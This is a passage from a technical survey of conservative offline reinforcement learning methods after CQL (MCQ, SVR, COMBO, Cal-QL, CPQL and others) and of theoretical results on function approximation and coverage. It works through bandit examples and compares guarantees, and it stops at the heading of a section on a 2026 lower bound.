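Queries to the expert still only help the learner match the expert. To find out whether B or C beats A, someone has to try them. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) studies bandits in which a learner starts from recorded data and then acts for a number of rounds. A pessimistic learner with the 100 records of A keeps taking A. An optimistic one, which ranks actions by the upper end of their confidence intervals, begins with B and C. If both earn nothing, it takes each of them about 23 times over 10,000 decisions, with confidence intervals wide enough to hold over that many rounds, and loses about 23 of the 5,000 units of reward it could have had. If C always earns 1, it gains almost 0.5 per decision. In a deployment of only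 ten decisions, it could spend all ten on B and C and earn nothing. The paper's algorithm moves from the pessimistic rule to the optimistic one as rounds accumulate, and provably performs nearly as well as the better of the two at any point.

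## 2021 to 2026: successors that change the penalty

CQL's penalty depends on how often the policy takes an action compared with how often the data show it. For an even split between A and B in the bandit, it lowers B's estimate and raises A's, and more records in the same proportions would not change that. *Supported Value Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the general pattern. Once the policy has found a good action that is rare in the data, CQL lowers its value and raises the values of common bad ones. If most of the recorded decisions were mediocre, the learned policy tends to stay mediocre too.

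A smaller $\alpha$ reduces this effect but also weakens the protection against unsupported actions. CQL's successors are designed to keep the protection without holding the policy so close to the data. Some penalise only certain actions or states, others vary the penalty's strength, and one uses several recorded steps in each target. The bounds in several of their theorems still divide by the behaviour policy's probability of an action, so the bounds are not finite for a policy that takes an unrecorded action.

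### Penalising only unsupported actions

Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, leave the supported actions alone and give every other action a value just below the best supported one:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow\max_{a':\,\pi_\beta(a'\mid s)>0}Q(s,a')-m\qquad\text{if }\pi_\beta(a\mid s)=0,$$

where $m$ is a small positive margin. In the bandit, C gets a value just under 0.6 and the greedy policy takes B. C's true reward may be far lower than that, but the overestimate does no harm as long as C never has the highest value. Pushing C further down can do harm, because a network that generalises may lower its neighbours as well, as the straight line through the three doses did to B.

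Lyu and colleagues prove that these updates converge at the supported actions. The resulting values lie between those of the behaviour policy and those of the best policy that uses only supported actions, and the learned policy earns at least as much as the behaviour policy. The proofs don't need every action to appear in the data. They do need exact rewards and transitions and the true support of $\pi_\beta$, so they leave out sampling error. (In 2024 Lyu and colleagues corrected one case in the definition of the update. They say the correction barely affects the theory and leaves the practical algorithm unchanged.)

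The practical algorithm, MCQ, has to estimate the support. Like BCQ, it trains a generative network to produce actions like those in the data. It then adds a second regression to the ordinary one:

$$w\,\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]+(1-w)\,\mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\pi}\big[(Q(s,a)-y')^2\big].$$

Here $y$ is the usual target and $y'$ is the highest estimated value among ten actions from the generative network. If that network produces an unsupported action with an inflated value, $y'$ is inflated too. Lyu and colleagues show that if the fitted policy is within total variation distance $\varepsilon$ of $\pi_\beta$ at every state, the expected excess is at most a fraction $1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{10}$ of the largest possible return, which is 18% for $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 65% for $\varepsilon=0.05$. They title the result "No erroneous overestimation will occur", which is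 true only if the fitted policy matches $\pi_\beta$ almost perfectly.

In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, MCQ averaged 79.2 over the 15 D4RL datasets for walking robots, and CQL averaged 67.3 on the same revised data, with four seeds each. MCQ's gains were mostly on poor data. On Hopper's random data MCQ scored 31.8 and CQL scored 7.9, while on HalfCheetah's expert data they scored 96.2 and 96.3. However, MCQ is sensitive to its parameter $w$, which Lyu and colleagues tuned for each task. On the two datasets they examined, the Q-values collapsed when $w$ was 0.5 or lower. In a comparison by Kim and Oh, MCQ was also worse than CQL on five of the six AntMaze datasets, scoring 2.5 against CQL's 15.8 on one of the large mazes.

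Mao and colleagues penalise unsupported actions without first having to identify them. Their method, SVR, adds this term to the Bellman error:

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim u}\big[(Q-Q_{\min})^2\big]-\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\frac{u(a\mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}(Q-Q_{\min})^2\Big]\Big).$$

$Q_{\min}$ is the lowest value any policy could have, and $u$ is any distribution that gives every action some probability. In the bandit, let $u$ give each action probability $1/3$ and let $Q_{\min}=0$. The first average is $(Q_A^2+Q_B^2+Q_C^2)/3$. In the second, dividing by $\pi_\beta$ cancels the data shares of 0.8 and 0.2, which leaves $(Q_A^2+Q_B^2)/3$. The difference is $Q_C^2/3$, so the penalty pulls C towards zero and has no effect on A or B.

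SVR has the strongest theorem about the learned policy among the methods in this line. Its Q-value estimates converge to the policy's exact value at supported actions and to $Q_{\min}$ elsewhere. Each round of policy improvement then makes the policy strictly better in at least one state until it is the best policy within the support. The theorem requires neither full coverage nor a small $\alpha$, and CQL has no such result.

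The theorem assumes a table of values, exact Bellman updates and known probabilities $\pi_\beta$. In practice, SVR estimates the probabilities by fitting a Gaussian to the recorded actions. If the fitted model gave A a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.8, the two averages would no longer cancel, leaving a term of about $-0.048\,Q_A^2$ before weighting, which would raise the value of A. Mao and colleagues argue that SVR tolerates such errors better than other methods because it needs the probabilities only at recorded pairs, where they are easiest to estimate.

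To test the theorem, they built a small maze, recorded 10,000 random transitions and deleted every rightward move in one corner. SVR found the best route that the remaining data allowed, while CQL never settled on a policy and performed poorly. On D4RL, SVR scored 103.5 on Hopper's medium data against 53.0 for CQL. On Walker2d's medium-expert data the scores were close, at 109.3 for SVR and 107.9 for CQL.

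In the theory of both methods, an action is either supported by the data or not, so their tabular rules choose C after a single lucky record, as BCQ's does.

*Beyond Penalization* (2026) tries to encourage some unsupported actions. It uses the reconstruction error of a diffusion model, a type of generative network, to sort the policy's actions into supported, beneficial and harmful ones, and suppresses only the harmful ones. In a check on 10,000 recorded states, the supposedly beneficial actions had higher estimated values than the harmful ones. But those estimates come from the learned Q-function, and the dataset contains no rewards for these actions to confirm them.

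### Penalising unusual states

CQL applies its penalty at recorded states, but the learned policy may visit others. *COMBO* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) extends the penalty to such states. It first trains a dynamics model, a network that predicts the next state and reward, then runs the current policy inside the model, starting from recorded states. It lowers the values of the state-action pairs the policy visits there and raises the values of the recorded pairs.

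Let $\hat d^\pi(s,a)$ be how often the policy visits a pair in the model and $\mu(s,a)$ how often the data contain it. The Bellman error uses a mixture of the two, with a share $f$ of real records. If the simulated records come from the current policy, the tabular update is

$$\hat Q^{k+1}(s,a)=\text{target}-\alpha\,\frac{\hat d^\pi(s,a)-\mu(s,a)}{f\mu(s,a)+(1-f)\hat d^\pi(s,a)}.$$

At a pair without records, the fraction equals $1/(1-f)$. CQL's penalty has no finite value there, but COMBO's is $2\alpha$ when half of the records are real ($f=0.5$), so COMBO's estimates depend on the model's predictions. Suppose the model predicts a reward of 0.9 for C, whose true reward is 0. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $f=0.5$, COMBO estimates 0.7 for the policy "always take C" and 0.47 for "always take B". The estimate for C would stay above both the estimate for B and C's true value until $\alpha$ reached 0.45.

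Yu and colleagues prove that, for a large enough $\alpha$, COMBO's estimated value is a lower bound on average over the starting states, but it can be too high at some recorded states, unlike in CQL. This $\alpha$ must outweigh the model's error, which cannot be measured at state-action pairs missing from the dataset. They also give a condition under which COMBO is less pessimistic than CQL. The condition depends on how the learned policy compares with the behaviour policy at simulated states, where the dataset may not show what the behaviour policy would do.

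The safe-improvement result bounds how much worse the learned policy can be than the behaviour policy. The bound is $f$ times a sampling error, plus $1-f$ times the model's error, minus a gain proportional to $\alpha$. The sampling error contains $D_{\mathrm{CQL}}$, so the bound is infinite whenever $f>0$ and the learned policy takes an unrecorded action at a state it visits. The proof treats a count of zero as a small positive number to avoid infinities elsewhere, and assumes that the learned policy incurs a larger average penalty than the behaviour policy.

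COMBO's advantage was largest when the task changed. Yu and colleagues took data from HalfCheetah agents that had learned to run and replaced the rewards with rewards for jumping. COMBO reached a return of 5,309, compared with 741 for CQL and 1,809 for the best episode in the data. With data from a robot arm that had learned to open a door, COMBO closed the door in 98% of attempts and CQL in 37%. Yu and colleagues chose COMBO's settings without running any policy, by picking the ones with the lowest penalty.

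On the standard D4RL tasks for walking robots, COMBO had the best score on 9 of 12 datasets, but the CQL scores came from the 2020 paper. On Hopper's mixed data, for instance, COMBO scored 89.5 and CQL scored 48.6. When other groups later ran CQL on the revised version of that dataset, it came close to COMBO's score or passed it.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative State Value Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, penalise the values of states instead of the values of actions. Let $d_{\mathcal D}(s)$ be the distribution of states in the data and $d(s)$ another distribution of states that the learner picks. The update is

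$$\hat V^{k+1}(s)=\text{target}-\alpha\Big(\frac{d(s)}{d_{\mathcal D}(s)}-1\Big).$$

If one state makes up 90% of the data and another 10%, and $d$ gives each a weight of one half, then with $\alpha=0.1$ the common state gains 0.04 and the rare one loses 0.4. The penalty is the same for every action at a given state. In the bandit, which has a single state, it is always zero, so it would not stop the learner from choosing C. The practical method, CSVE, therefore also trains its policy mainly to imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with higher estimated values.

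Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound on the average value under $d$ for large enough $\alpha$, an upper limit on overestimation at recorded states, and a safe-improvement result like CQL's. All three assume that $d$ contains only states that occur in the data, because the update divides by $d_{\mathcal D}(s)$. But the method is meant to penalise states outside the data, and the algorithm takes $d$ from a dynamics model that predicts the policy's next states. The safe-improvement bound also contains $\pi/\pi_\beta$, so it is infinite for unrecorded actions. In Kim and Oh's comparison, CSVE averaged 74.8 on the walking robots and CQL averaged 67.3. On Hopper, CSVE scored higher than CQL with the medium data (96.7 against 53.0) but lower with the medium-expert data (94.1 against 105.6).

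A third method handles small disturbances to recorded states, such as sensor noise. Jiang, Yao and Tan (2023), in *Contextual Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add noise to a recorded state and train a network to predict which action would still lead to the recorded next state. They raise the value of that action and lower the value of the action the policy chooses. Without noise, the method reduces to CQL. The analysis assumes that the behaviour policy can move from any state to any other in one step, which is not true of any walking robot. The method scored 101.2 on Hopper's mixed data, but the comparison again uses CQL's 2020 score of 48.6.

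### Varying the strength of the penalty

A single $\alpha$ works poorly when the data are more varied in some states than in others. Anikait Singh, Aviral Kumar and colleagues studied this problem in 2022, using driving as an example. Nearly everyone stops at a red light, but drivers merge onto a motorway in many ways, some of them bad. A policy has to stay close to the data at the light and should be free to differ from most drivers when merging.

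Suppose that for one type of patient, 5% of the records show a treatment that always works and 95% show one that never does. With $\alpha=0.5$, CQL's penalised problem gives the good treatment a probability of 0.10. The probability reaches 1 only when $\alpha$ falls to 0.025, which may be too low to keep the policy from choosing unsupported actions for other types of patient.

Singh and colleagues modify CQL to lower the values of actions drawn from a mixture of the current policy and a second policy, which they train to find poor actions that are common in the data. Lowering the values of these common poor actions partly cancels the increase that CQL would otherwise give them. If the mixture has equal parts, the current policy always gives the good treatment, and the second policy always gives the bad one, the penalty on the good treatment falls from $19\alpha$ to $9\alpha$. The bad treatment's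 value rises by $0.47\alpha$ instead of $\alpha$.

"Offline RL With Realistic Datasets: Heteroskedasticity and Support Constraints" (2022) shows theoretically that when the best distance between the policy and the data varies between states, a constraint applied equally in every state gives a weaker guarantee of improvement. Its method, CQL (ReDS), lets that distance vary but still needs coverage, because the policy can choose only among actions that the data contain. The paper reports better results than CQL on Atari games, navigation tasks and robot manipulation from images.

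Joey Hong, Aviral Kumar and Sergey Levine proposed a different solution, confidence-conditioned value functions, in the same year. Their Q-function takes the failure probability $\delta$ as an extra input, and $Q(s,a,\delta)$ is a lower bound that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. One training run produces policies with many degrees of caution. For 200 bandit records with the usual means and shares, the Hoeffding penalty from LCB gives A the higher lower bound at 90% confidence and B the higher one at 70%.

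An agent can switch between policies for different confidence levels while it runs, depending on the rewards it receives. The lower bound on value holds at every confidence level without full coverage, because an action with few records gets a low value. But the penalty depends on record counts, so neural networks need a substitute for them, and choosing the level from experience requires some interaction with the environment. The method did better than existing conservative methods in tests on tasks with discrete actions.

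Later methods adjust the weight more finely. *Learning to Trust Bellman Updates* (2025) adapts the regularisation to each state. Zhou and colleagues set $\alpha$ using an uncertainty score from a separate network, which they train on the dataset to output a number near 1 for familiar actions and near 0 for unfamiliar ones. In its simplest form, the weight is a maximum value times one minus this score.

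Zhou and colleagues also ask an expert whether the recorded action or the policy's is better, but only when the policy's action is close enough to the data. In their experiments, the "expert" was the Q-function of a stronger policy trained offline and then online. The queries add information that the dataset doesn't contain, so any improvement over CQL is not due to the adaptive weight alone.

### Using several recorded steps

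Kim and Oh keep CQL's penalty and change the Bellman target. CQL's target uses one recorded reward and then relies on the estimated value of whatever the policy would do next. Their method, Conservative Peng's Q(λ), or CPQL, follows the recorded trajectory for longer. For consecutive records $i, i+1,\dots$ it computes, from the last one backwards,

$$G_i=r_i+\gamma\big[(1-\lambda)\,Q(s_{i+1},\pi)+\lambda\,G_{i+1}\big],$$

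where $Q(s,\pi)$ is the estimated value of the policy's action and $\lambda$ is at least 0 and less than 1. With $\lambda=0$ this is CQL's target. Larger values give more weight to the rewards that actually followed. Kim and Oh use segments of five steps.

With long trajectories, the estimates converge to the values of a mixture policy that follows the recorded behaviour with probability $\lambda$ at each step and $\pi$ otherwise, so errors at unsupported actions have less influence. In the repeated bandit with $\gamma=0.9$, where the network always values C 0.3 higher than B, fitted Q-iteration's estimate for B settled at 8.7, but the true value is 6. With $\lambda=0.5$, the estimate would settle at 7.0, even without a penalty.

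The first theorem gives a lower bound, like CQL's, on the value of the mixture policy. The $\alpha$ it requires contains the factor $1/\big((1-\gamma\lambda)(1-\lambda)\big)$, which is 3.6 for $\gamma=0.9$ and $\lambda=0.5$. The theory therefore requires a larger $\alpha$ than in CQL, although Kim and Oh present the method as one that works with mild conservatism and support this with experiments.

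Theorem 2 compares the mixture with the recorded behaviour. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that maximises the estimated value of the mixture. Then

$$J\big(\lambda\hat\pi_\beta+(1-\lambda)\hat\pi\big)\;\ge\;J(\hat\pi_\beta)+\frac{\alpha(1-\lambda)}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_s\big[D_{\mathrm{CQL}}(\hat\pi,\hat\pi_\beta)(s)\big]-\text{sampling error},$$

where the average is over the states the mixture visits. For $\lambda=0$ this is CQL's own safe-improvement theorem. The mixture can also stay closer to the data than CQL does. In the bandit with $\alpha=0.1$, $\hat\pi$ is again $(0.72,\,0.28,\,0)$, and mixing it equally with the data gives $(0.76,\,0.24,\,0)$, which earns 0.524 instead of 0.528.

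Theorem 3 compares the mixture with the optimal policy, which none of CQL's theorems do. Writing TV for total variation distance, it states that

$$J(\pi^*)-J\big(\lambda\hat\pi_\beta+(1-\lambda)\hat\pi\big)\;\le\;\frac{2\lambda R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\mathbb E_s\big[\mathrm{TV}(\pi^*,\hat\pi_\beta)\big]+\frac{2\alpha(1-\lambda)}{1-\gamma}\mathbb E_s\Big[\mathrm{TV}(\pi^*,\hat\pi)\Big(\xi+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}D_{\mathrm{CQL}}(\hat\pi,\hat\pi_\beta)\Big)\Big]+\text{sampling error},$$

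with

$$\xi(s)=\sum_a\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)+\hat\pi(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}.$$

The first term is the loss from following the recorded behaviour part of the time, and the second is the loss from the penalty. Kim and Oh say earlier conservative methods could not guarantee near-optimality. That is true of CQL, but pessimistic value iteration had a guarantee against any covered policy in 2020, and its bound goes to zero as records accumulate. With fixed $\lambda$ and $\alpha$, the first two terms above do not shrink as the dataset grows. In the repeated bandit, if B is the best action and $\lambda=0.5$, the first term alone is 80, although no return can exceed 10.

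The theorem also assumes coverage. Both $\xi$ and the sampling error divide by $\hat\pi_\beta(a\mid s)$, so the data must contain every action that either the optimal or the learned policy takes at the relevant states. Kim and Oh acknowledge that the ratios can grow to infinity, and that the bound improves on CQL's case only under suitable coverage and behaviour quality.

In their experiments with five seeds, CPQL did much better than CQL overall:

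| D4RL tasks | CQL, average score | CPQL, average score |
|---|---|---|
| Walking robots (15 datasets) | 67.3 | 83.5 |
| Robotic hand (8 datasets) | 11.7 | 20.8 |
| AntMaze (6 datasets) | 50.6 | 66.3 |

CQL still scored higher than CPQL on one of the small mazes, 84.0 against 68.6. Kim and Oh varied $\alpha$ on several Walker2d datasets and found that CPQL's score changed less than CQL's. They caution that performance may fall on low-quality data, where the recorded actions are poor choices, and that one-step targets can work better there.

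### Training that continues online

Some users can let the policy act after offline training and keep learning from the results, but conservative estimates can make the policy perform worse at first. Suppose the estimated values after offline training are 0.2 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.1 for C, while the true rewards are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3. If the agent tries C first, it learns that C earns 0.3. C now looks better than B, so the policy switches to an action that earns half as much. It returns to B only after more trials have corrected the other values. In deep networks, this correction can undo much of what the agent learned offline.

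Mitsuhiko Nakamoto, Yuexiang Zhai and colleagues proposed a simple change in 2023, called Cal-QL, for "calibrated" Q-learning. They replace the first mean in CQL's penalty with

$$\mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\pi}\big[\max\big(Q(s,a),\,V^{\mathrm{ref}}(s)\big)\big],$$

where $V^{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the value of a reference policy. Once an action's value falls to $V^{\mathrm{ref}}(s)$, the penalty stops lowering it. The reference is usually the behaviour policy, whose value the learner can estimate from the rewards that followed each recorded state, without modelling its action probabilities. In the bandit this value is 0.52, so the policy's estimated value should stay at 0.52 or above, and a C that earns 0.3 does not look attractive.

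To see why this helps, split the loss of a greedy policy at its starting state into two parts:

$$V^*-V^\pi=\big(V^*-\max_a Q\big)+\big(\max_a Q-V^\pi\big).$$

The first part is large if the values are too low, and calibration limits it to the gap between the best policy and the reference. The second part is large if the values are too high, which the conservative penalty is meant to prevent. Nakamoto and colleagues use this decomposition to bound the total loss during the online phase. Their bound assumes properties of the function class, such as Bellman completeness, but it doesn't require full coverage, because a good reference policy can make up for poor coverage. If the reference is poor, the floor is low and gives little protection. Cal-QL did best on 9 of the 11 fine-tuning tasks in their paper.

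Other successors ease the transition to online training by starting with less pessimistic values. Lyu and colleagues trained MCQ offline for a million steps and then online for 100,000, on random and mixed data from three robots. MCQ did better than CQL and three other methods on all six datasets. Kim and Oh ran a similar test with 250,000 offline and 300,000 online steps. When they trained with CQL and continued with SAC, performance dropped at the start of online training, and the drop was worse for larger $\alpha$. Cal-QL avoided the drop but then improved much more slowly. When they trained with CPQL and continued with the same multi-step method without the penalty, performance either didn't drop or recovered quickly.

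### Assumptions and guarantees compared

| Method | What the analysis needs | Guarantee | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCQ | The behaviour policy's support, or a nearly perfect model of the policy | At least the behaviour policy's return, without sampling error | Worse than CQL on most AntMaze data |
| SVR | The behaviour policy's probabilities and exact updates | Reaches the best policy within the support | A single lucky record counts as support |
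| COMBO | Records of the policy's actions and an accurate dynamics model | Lower bound averaged over starting states; safe improvement | Model errors can make unsupported actions look good |
| CSVE | Data on every penalised state and on the policy's actions | Lower bound on average; safe improvement | The penalty doesn't distinguish between actions |
| Contextual CQL | Any state can follow any other in one step | Reduces to CQL at undisturbed states | The assumption fails for physical systems |
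| Reweighted CQL | Some records of good actions in each state | Theory covers the cost of a uniform constraint | Still lowers rare good actions, though less |
| Confidence-conditioned values | Record counts or a substitute | Lower bound at every confidence level | Choosing the level takes interaction |
| Cal-QL | Reference values at recorded states; Bellman completeness | Limited loss during online training | A poor reference gives little protection |
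| CPQL | Records of the learned and optimal policies' actions | Safe improvement; a bound on the gap to the optimal policy | That bound doesn't vanish with more data |

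## 2021 to 2026: does the guarantee survive function approximation?

Most of the theorems so far treat the Q-function as a table, so their rates grow with the number of states $S$ or their penalties rely on counts. Such guarantees don't help when the states are camera images, but a neural network can still learn from images because it generalises across them. A guarantee for a network should therefore depend on the size of its function class $\mathcal F$, usually through $\log|\mathcal F|$, rather than on $S$.

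In supervised learning, such a guarantee needs only realizability, meaning that the function class contains the function being learned. Jiang and Xie point out that realizability is often not enough in reinforcement learning. Much of the theoretical work since 2021 has studied what else a learner needs when the data cover only one good policy.

### The trouble with realizability

One way to copy supervised learning is to skip value functions and use importance sampling to estimate a policy's return from whole recorded trajectories. Each trajectory is weighted by the product of $\pi(a\mid s)/\pi_\beta(a\mid s)$ over its steps. The estimate is right on average, and a user can compute it on held-out data, like a classifier's error rate. But the weights can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Jiang and Xie give the example of a single state with two actions and a behaviour policy that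 picks between them at random. If the policy being evaluated always takes the first action, then over 30 steps only about one trajectory in a billion gets a nonzero weight, and that weight is about a billion. A Q-function needs much less data here because every step of every trajectory passes through the same state.

Learning a Q-function from noisy transitions raises a separate difficulty, the double-sampling problem. Suppose a treatment earns no immediate reward and leads with equal probability to a good state, where the final reward is 1, or a bad state, where it is 0. Without discounting, the treatment's value is 0.5. Suppose also that 60% of the records show the treatment and 20% show each final state. The last column gives the mean squared difference between each function's value and its own Bellman target.

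| Candidate | Treatment | Good state | Bad state | Squared Bellman error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True function | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Flat function | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

The flat function is wrong but has the smaller error, and more records would not change that. The true function's error comes entirely from noise, because its value for the treatment is 0.5 while its target is always 1 or 0.

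Bellman completeness makes it possible to subtract the noise. Write $\mathcal L(g,f)$ for the mean squared error of $g$ when it predicts the targets computed from $f$. The excess error of $f$ is

$$\mathcal E(f)=\mathcal L(f,f)-\min_{g\in\mathcal F}\mathcal L(g,f).$$

The true function's excess error is 0 because no function in the class predicts its targets better than it does. The true function predicts the flat function's targets perfectly, so the flat function's excess error is 0.10, and the learner can reject the flat function.

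This works because the class contains the Bellman update of both candidates. Adding a third function that values the good state at 0.8 and the bad state at 0.4 would break completeness, because its update values the treatment at 0.6 and no candidate does. Enlarging the class makes realizability more likely but can break completeness.

### All-policy coverage without completeness

In 2019 Chen and Jiang conjectured that every algorithm needs an assumption of this kind, even if the data cover everything any policy could visit. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved the conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (2021), using a problem in which only one decision matters.

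The safe action leads to a state that gives a known reward, slightly under 3/8, at every later step. The risky action leads to one of many intermediate states, and from there to a state that gives a reward of 1 forever or to one that gives 0 forever. In the first of two possible worlds, the risky action reaches the state with reward 1 a quarter of the time, so the safe action is better. In the second, it does so half the time, so the risky action is better.

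The dataset also contains decoys, intermediate states that no policy can reach. A decoy leads either to the state with reward 0 or to another state, Z, whose reward does not appear in the data.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states the risky action can reach | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a reachable state leads to reward 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that a decoy leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
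| Records of intermediate states that lead to reward 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Records of intermediate states that lead to Z | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Records of intermediate states that lead to reward 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The last three rows are the same in both worlds, so the overall frequencies don't help a learner tell the worlds apart. To do that, it has to see the same intermediate state more than once, which is rare when there are many intermediate states.

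Foster and colleagues chose Z's reward so that decoys and reachable states have the same value. The Q-function therefore doesn't depend on which states are decoys, and a class of two functions can contain the value function of every policy in both worlds. The concentrability coefficient is at most 16 for every policy. Even so, any algorithm with fewer than about $S^{1/3}$ records, up to a constant, loses a fixed fraction of the largest possible return in one of the worlds. For a million states, this is about 100 records, but if the states are all possible 100-by-100 black-and-white images, $S^{1/3}$ has about a thousand digits.

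The decoys cause the problem. If the data contained only reachable states, a learner could estimate the chance of reward 1 directly from the data. Foster and colleagues use the term over-coverage for this effect, in which extra data can do harm.

One might object that real data come from policies, which cannot visit unreachable states. Their second theorem covers this case by hiding the useful states among others that are reachable but unlikely. The number of records a learner needs is then at least of order

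$$\min\big\{S^{1/3}/(\log S)^2,\;2^{C/32},\;2^{1/(1-\gamma)}\big\},$$

where $C\ge64$ bounds the concentrability coefficient. At $C=64$ the second term is only 4, but at $C=640$ it is about a million. So this result is a serious obstacle only when coverage is fairly poor.

Realizability alone suffices in some settings. If transitions are deterministic, the Bellman targets have no noise, and all-policy coverage is enough. Tengyang Xie and Nan Jiang showed in 2021 that realizability also suffices with noisy transitions under a stricter coverage condition, $P(s'\mid s,a)\le C\mu(s')$ for every decision and next state. The hard problem violates this condition because decoys lead to Z and the data contain no records at Z. The condition is difficult to meet in practice. For example, if a decision always leads to a state that makes up a millionth of the data, $C$ is at least a million.

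### Covering one policy, with values for all of them

*Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) kept the completeness assumption but required the data to cover only a single policy. Xie and colleagues could not subtract a penalty at every state-action pair, as LCB does, because a function minus its penalty may lie outside the function class, and completeness guarantees nothing about the Bellman update of such a function. Jin and colleagues avoided this problem in 2020 because in a linear Markov decision process the update of any function is linear.

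The 2021 method is pessimistic only about the value of the starting state $s_0$. It applies the excess-error test to each policy separately, replacing the maximum in the targets with the average over that policy's actions.

1. For each policy $\pi$ in a class $\Pi$, keep the set $\mathcal F_\pi$ of functions whose excess error for that policy is below a threshold.
2. Take the lowest value that any function in $\mathcal F_\pi$ gives to $\pi$ at $s_0$.
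3. Choose the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

The threshold is large enough that $\mathcal F_\pi$ contains the true Q-function of $\pi$ with high probability, for all policies at once. The true return of any policy then lies between the lowest and highest values in its set. If $\hat\pi$ is the chosen policy and $\pi$ any other,

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\max_{f\in\mathcal F_\pi}f(s_0,\pi)-\min_{f\in\mathcal F_{\hat\pi}}f(s_0,\hat\pi)\;\le\;\max_{f\in\mathcal F_\pi}f(s_0,\pi)-\min_{f\in\mathcal F_\pi}f(s_0,\pi).$$

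The second step holds because $\hat\pi$ has the highest lowest value. The learned policy has dropped out, as in the proof for LCB, and what remains is the uncertainty about $\pi$. All functions in $\mathcal F_\pi$ have small Bellman errors on the data, and coverage of $\pi$ makes those errors small along its path too. With exact realizability and completeness, the loss is at most of order

$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal F||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

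where $C$ measures the coverage of $\pi$ alone. The older bound has the same form, but its coefficient is that of the worst-covered policy. With $\gamma=0.9$, rewards up to 1, $C=5$, a logarithm of 20 and a million records, the expression is 1, out of a largest possible return of 10.

The coefficient can also be smaller than the concentrability coefficient. It is the largest ratio, over all functions in the class, of mean squared Bellman error on the policy's path to mean squared Bellman error on the data. Let A, B and C again be doses of 1, 2 and 3 mg, with 80% of the records showing A and 20% showing B, and let the class contain all straight lines. If the error is a straight line in the dose, then $e(3)=2e(2)-e(1)$, so the squared error at C is at most $1/0.8+4/0.2=21.25$ times the mean squared error on the data. The policy "always take C" therefore has a coefficient of 21.25, although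 its concentrability coefficient is infinite.

With linear functions and few actions, the result needs fewer records than the 2020 bound by a factor of about the number of features. However, the procedure is impractical on large problems because it evaluates every policy in the class. Xie and colleagues also give a practical version, pessimistic soft policy iteration (PSPI), which starts from the uniform policy. At each iteration, it finds the function that minimises $f(s_0,\pi)+\lambda\,\mathcal E(f)$ for the current policy, where $\lambda$ weighs the excess error. It then multiplies the probability of each action by $e^{\eta f(s,a)}$, with a small step size $\eta$, and rescales. The final policy is a random mixture of all the intermediate ones. With $n$ records, its proven error shrinks as $n^{-1/5}$, so halving it takes 32 times as many records, compared with four times for the exact procedure.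 For linear classes the rate improves to $n^{-1/3}$, so halving the error takes eight times as many.

Ching-An Cheng and three co-authors followed in 2022 with ATAC, the adversarially trained actor-critic. Its value network, the critic, minimises

$$\mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\pi}[f(s,a)]-\mathbb E_{s,a\sim\mathcal D}[f(s,a)]+\beta\,\mathcal E(f),$$

where $\beta$ weighs the excess error, while the policy network tries to make the first difference large. That difference is CQL's penalty with $\mu=\pi$. It is zero for every $f$ if the policy equals the behaviour policy, so the best policy in this game has a worst-case advantage of at least zero over the behaviour policy. Since the policy's true Q-function is one of the functions the critic can choose, and its excess error is about zero, the true advantage is also at least zero, up to sampling error. This argument doesn't depend on $\beta$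 having a particular value, whereas CQL's theorems require a large enough $\alpha$.

### Learning only the optimal Q-function

PSPI and ATAC assume that the function class contains the value function of every candidate policy. CQL with discrete actions estimates only the optimal Q-function, so it needs a weaker realizability assumption, that the class contains $Q^*$. But the excess-error test then identifies only which functions might be $Q^*$, and doesn't measure the return of any particular policy.

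Two results from 2022 gave conditions under which single-policy coverage is enough for this approach. Instead of completeness, both assume a second function class that contains the density ratio $w^*=d^{\pi^*}/\mu$ or a closely related quantity. The learner keeps a candidate $f$ if the average of $w(s,a)$ times the Bellman error is close to zero for every $w$ in that class. Averaging lets the noise in the targets cancel, which avoids the double-sampling problem. However, the user must supply the class, and $w^*$ depends on both the unknown optimal policy and the data distribution.

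Density ratios are still not enough for a guarantee. Jinglin Chen and Nan Jiang also assumed a value gap, meaning that in every state the best action's value exceeds the second best's by at least $\Delta$. Wenhao Zhan and co-authors instead added a regulariser to the objective to penalise departures from the data.

The argument for the gap is short. Take a problem with $H$ steps, and let $f$ be the candidate with the lowest value at the starting state. $Q^*$ is also a candidate, so $f$ does not overestimate the optimal return. Adding up the Bellman equation along the path of $\pi^*$ then gives

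$$\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_h\big(\max_a f(s_h,a)-f(s_h,a_h)\big)\Big]\;\le\;\text{total Bellman error of } f \text{ along the path of } \pi^*.$$

If $f$ has a gap of $\Delta$, each step at which $\pi^*$ and the greedy policy of $f$ disagree adds at least $\Delta$ to the left side. The expected number of disagreements is therefore at most the Bellman error divided by $\Delta$. Each disagreement reduces the return by at most $H$, so the loss is at most $H/\Delta$ times the Bellman error. This bound becomes useless when two actions are nearly tied, because $\Delta$ is then close to zero.

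### The 2026 lower bound

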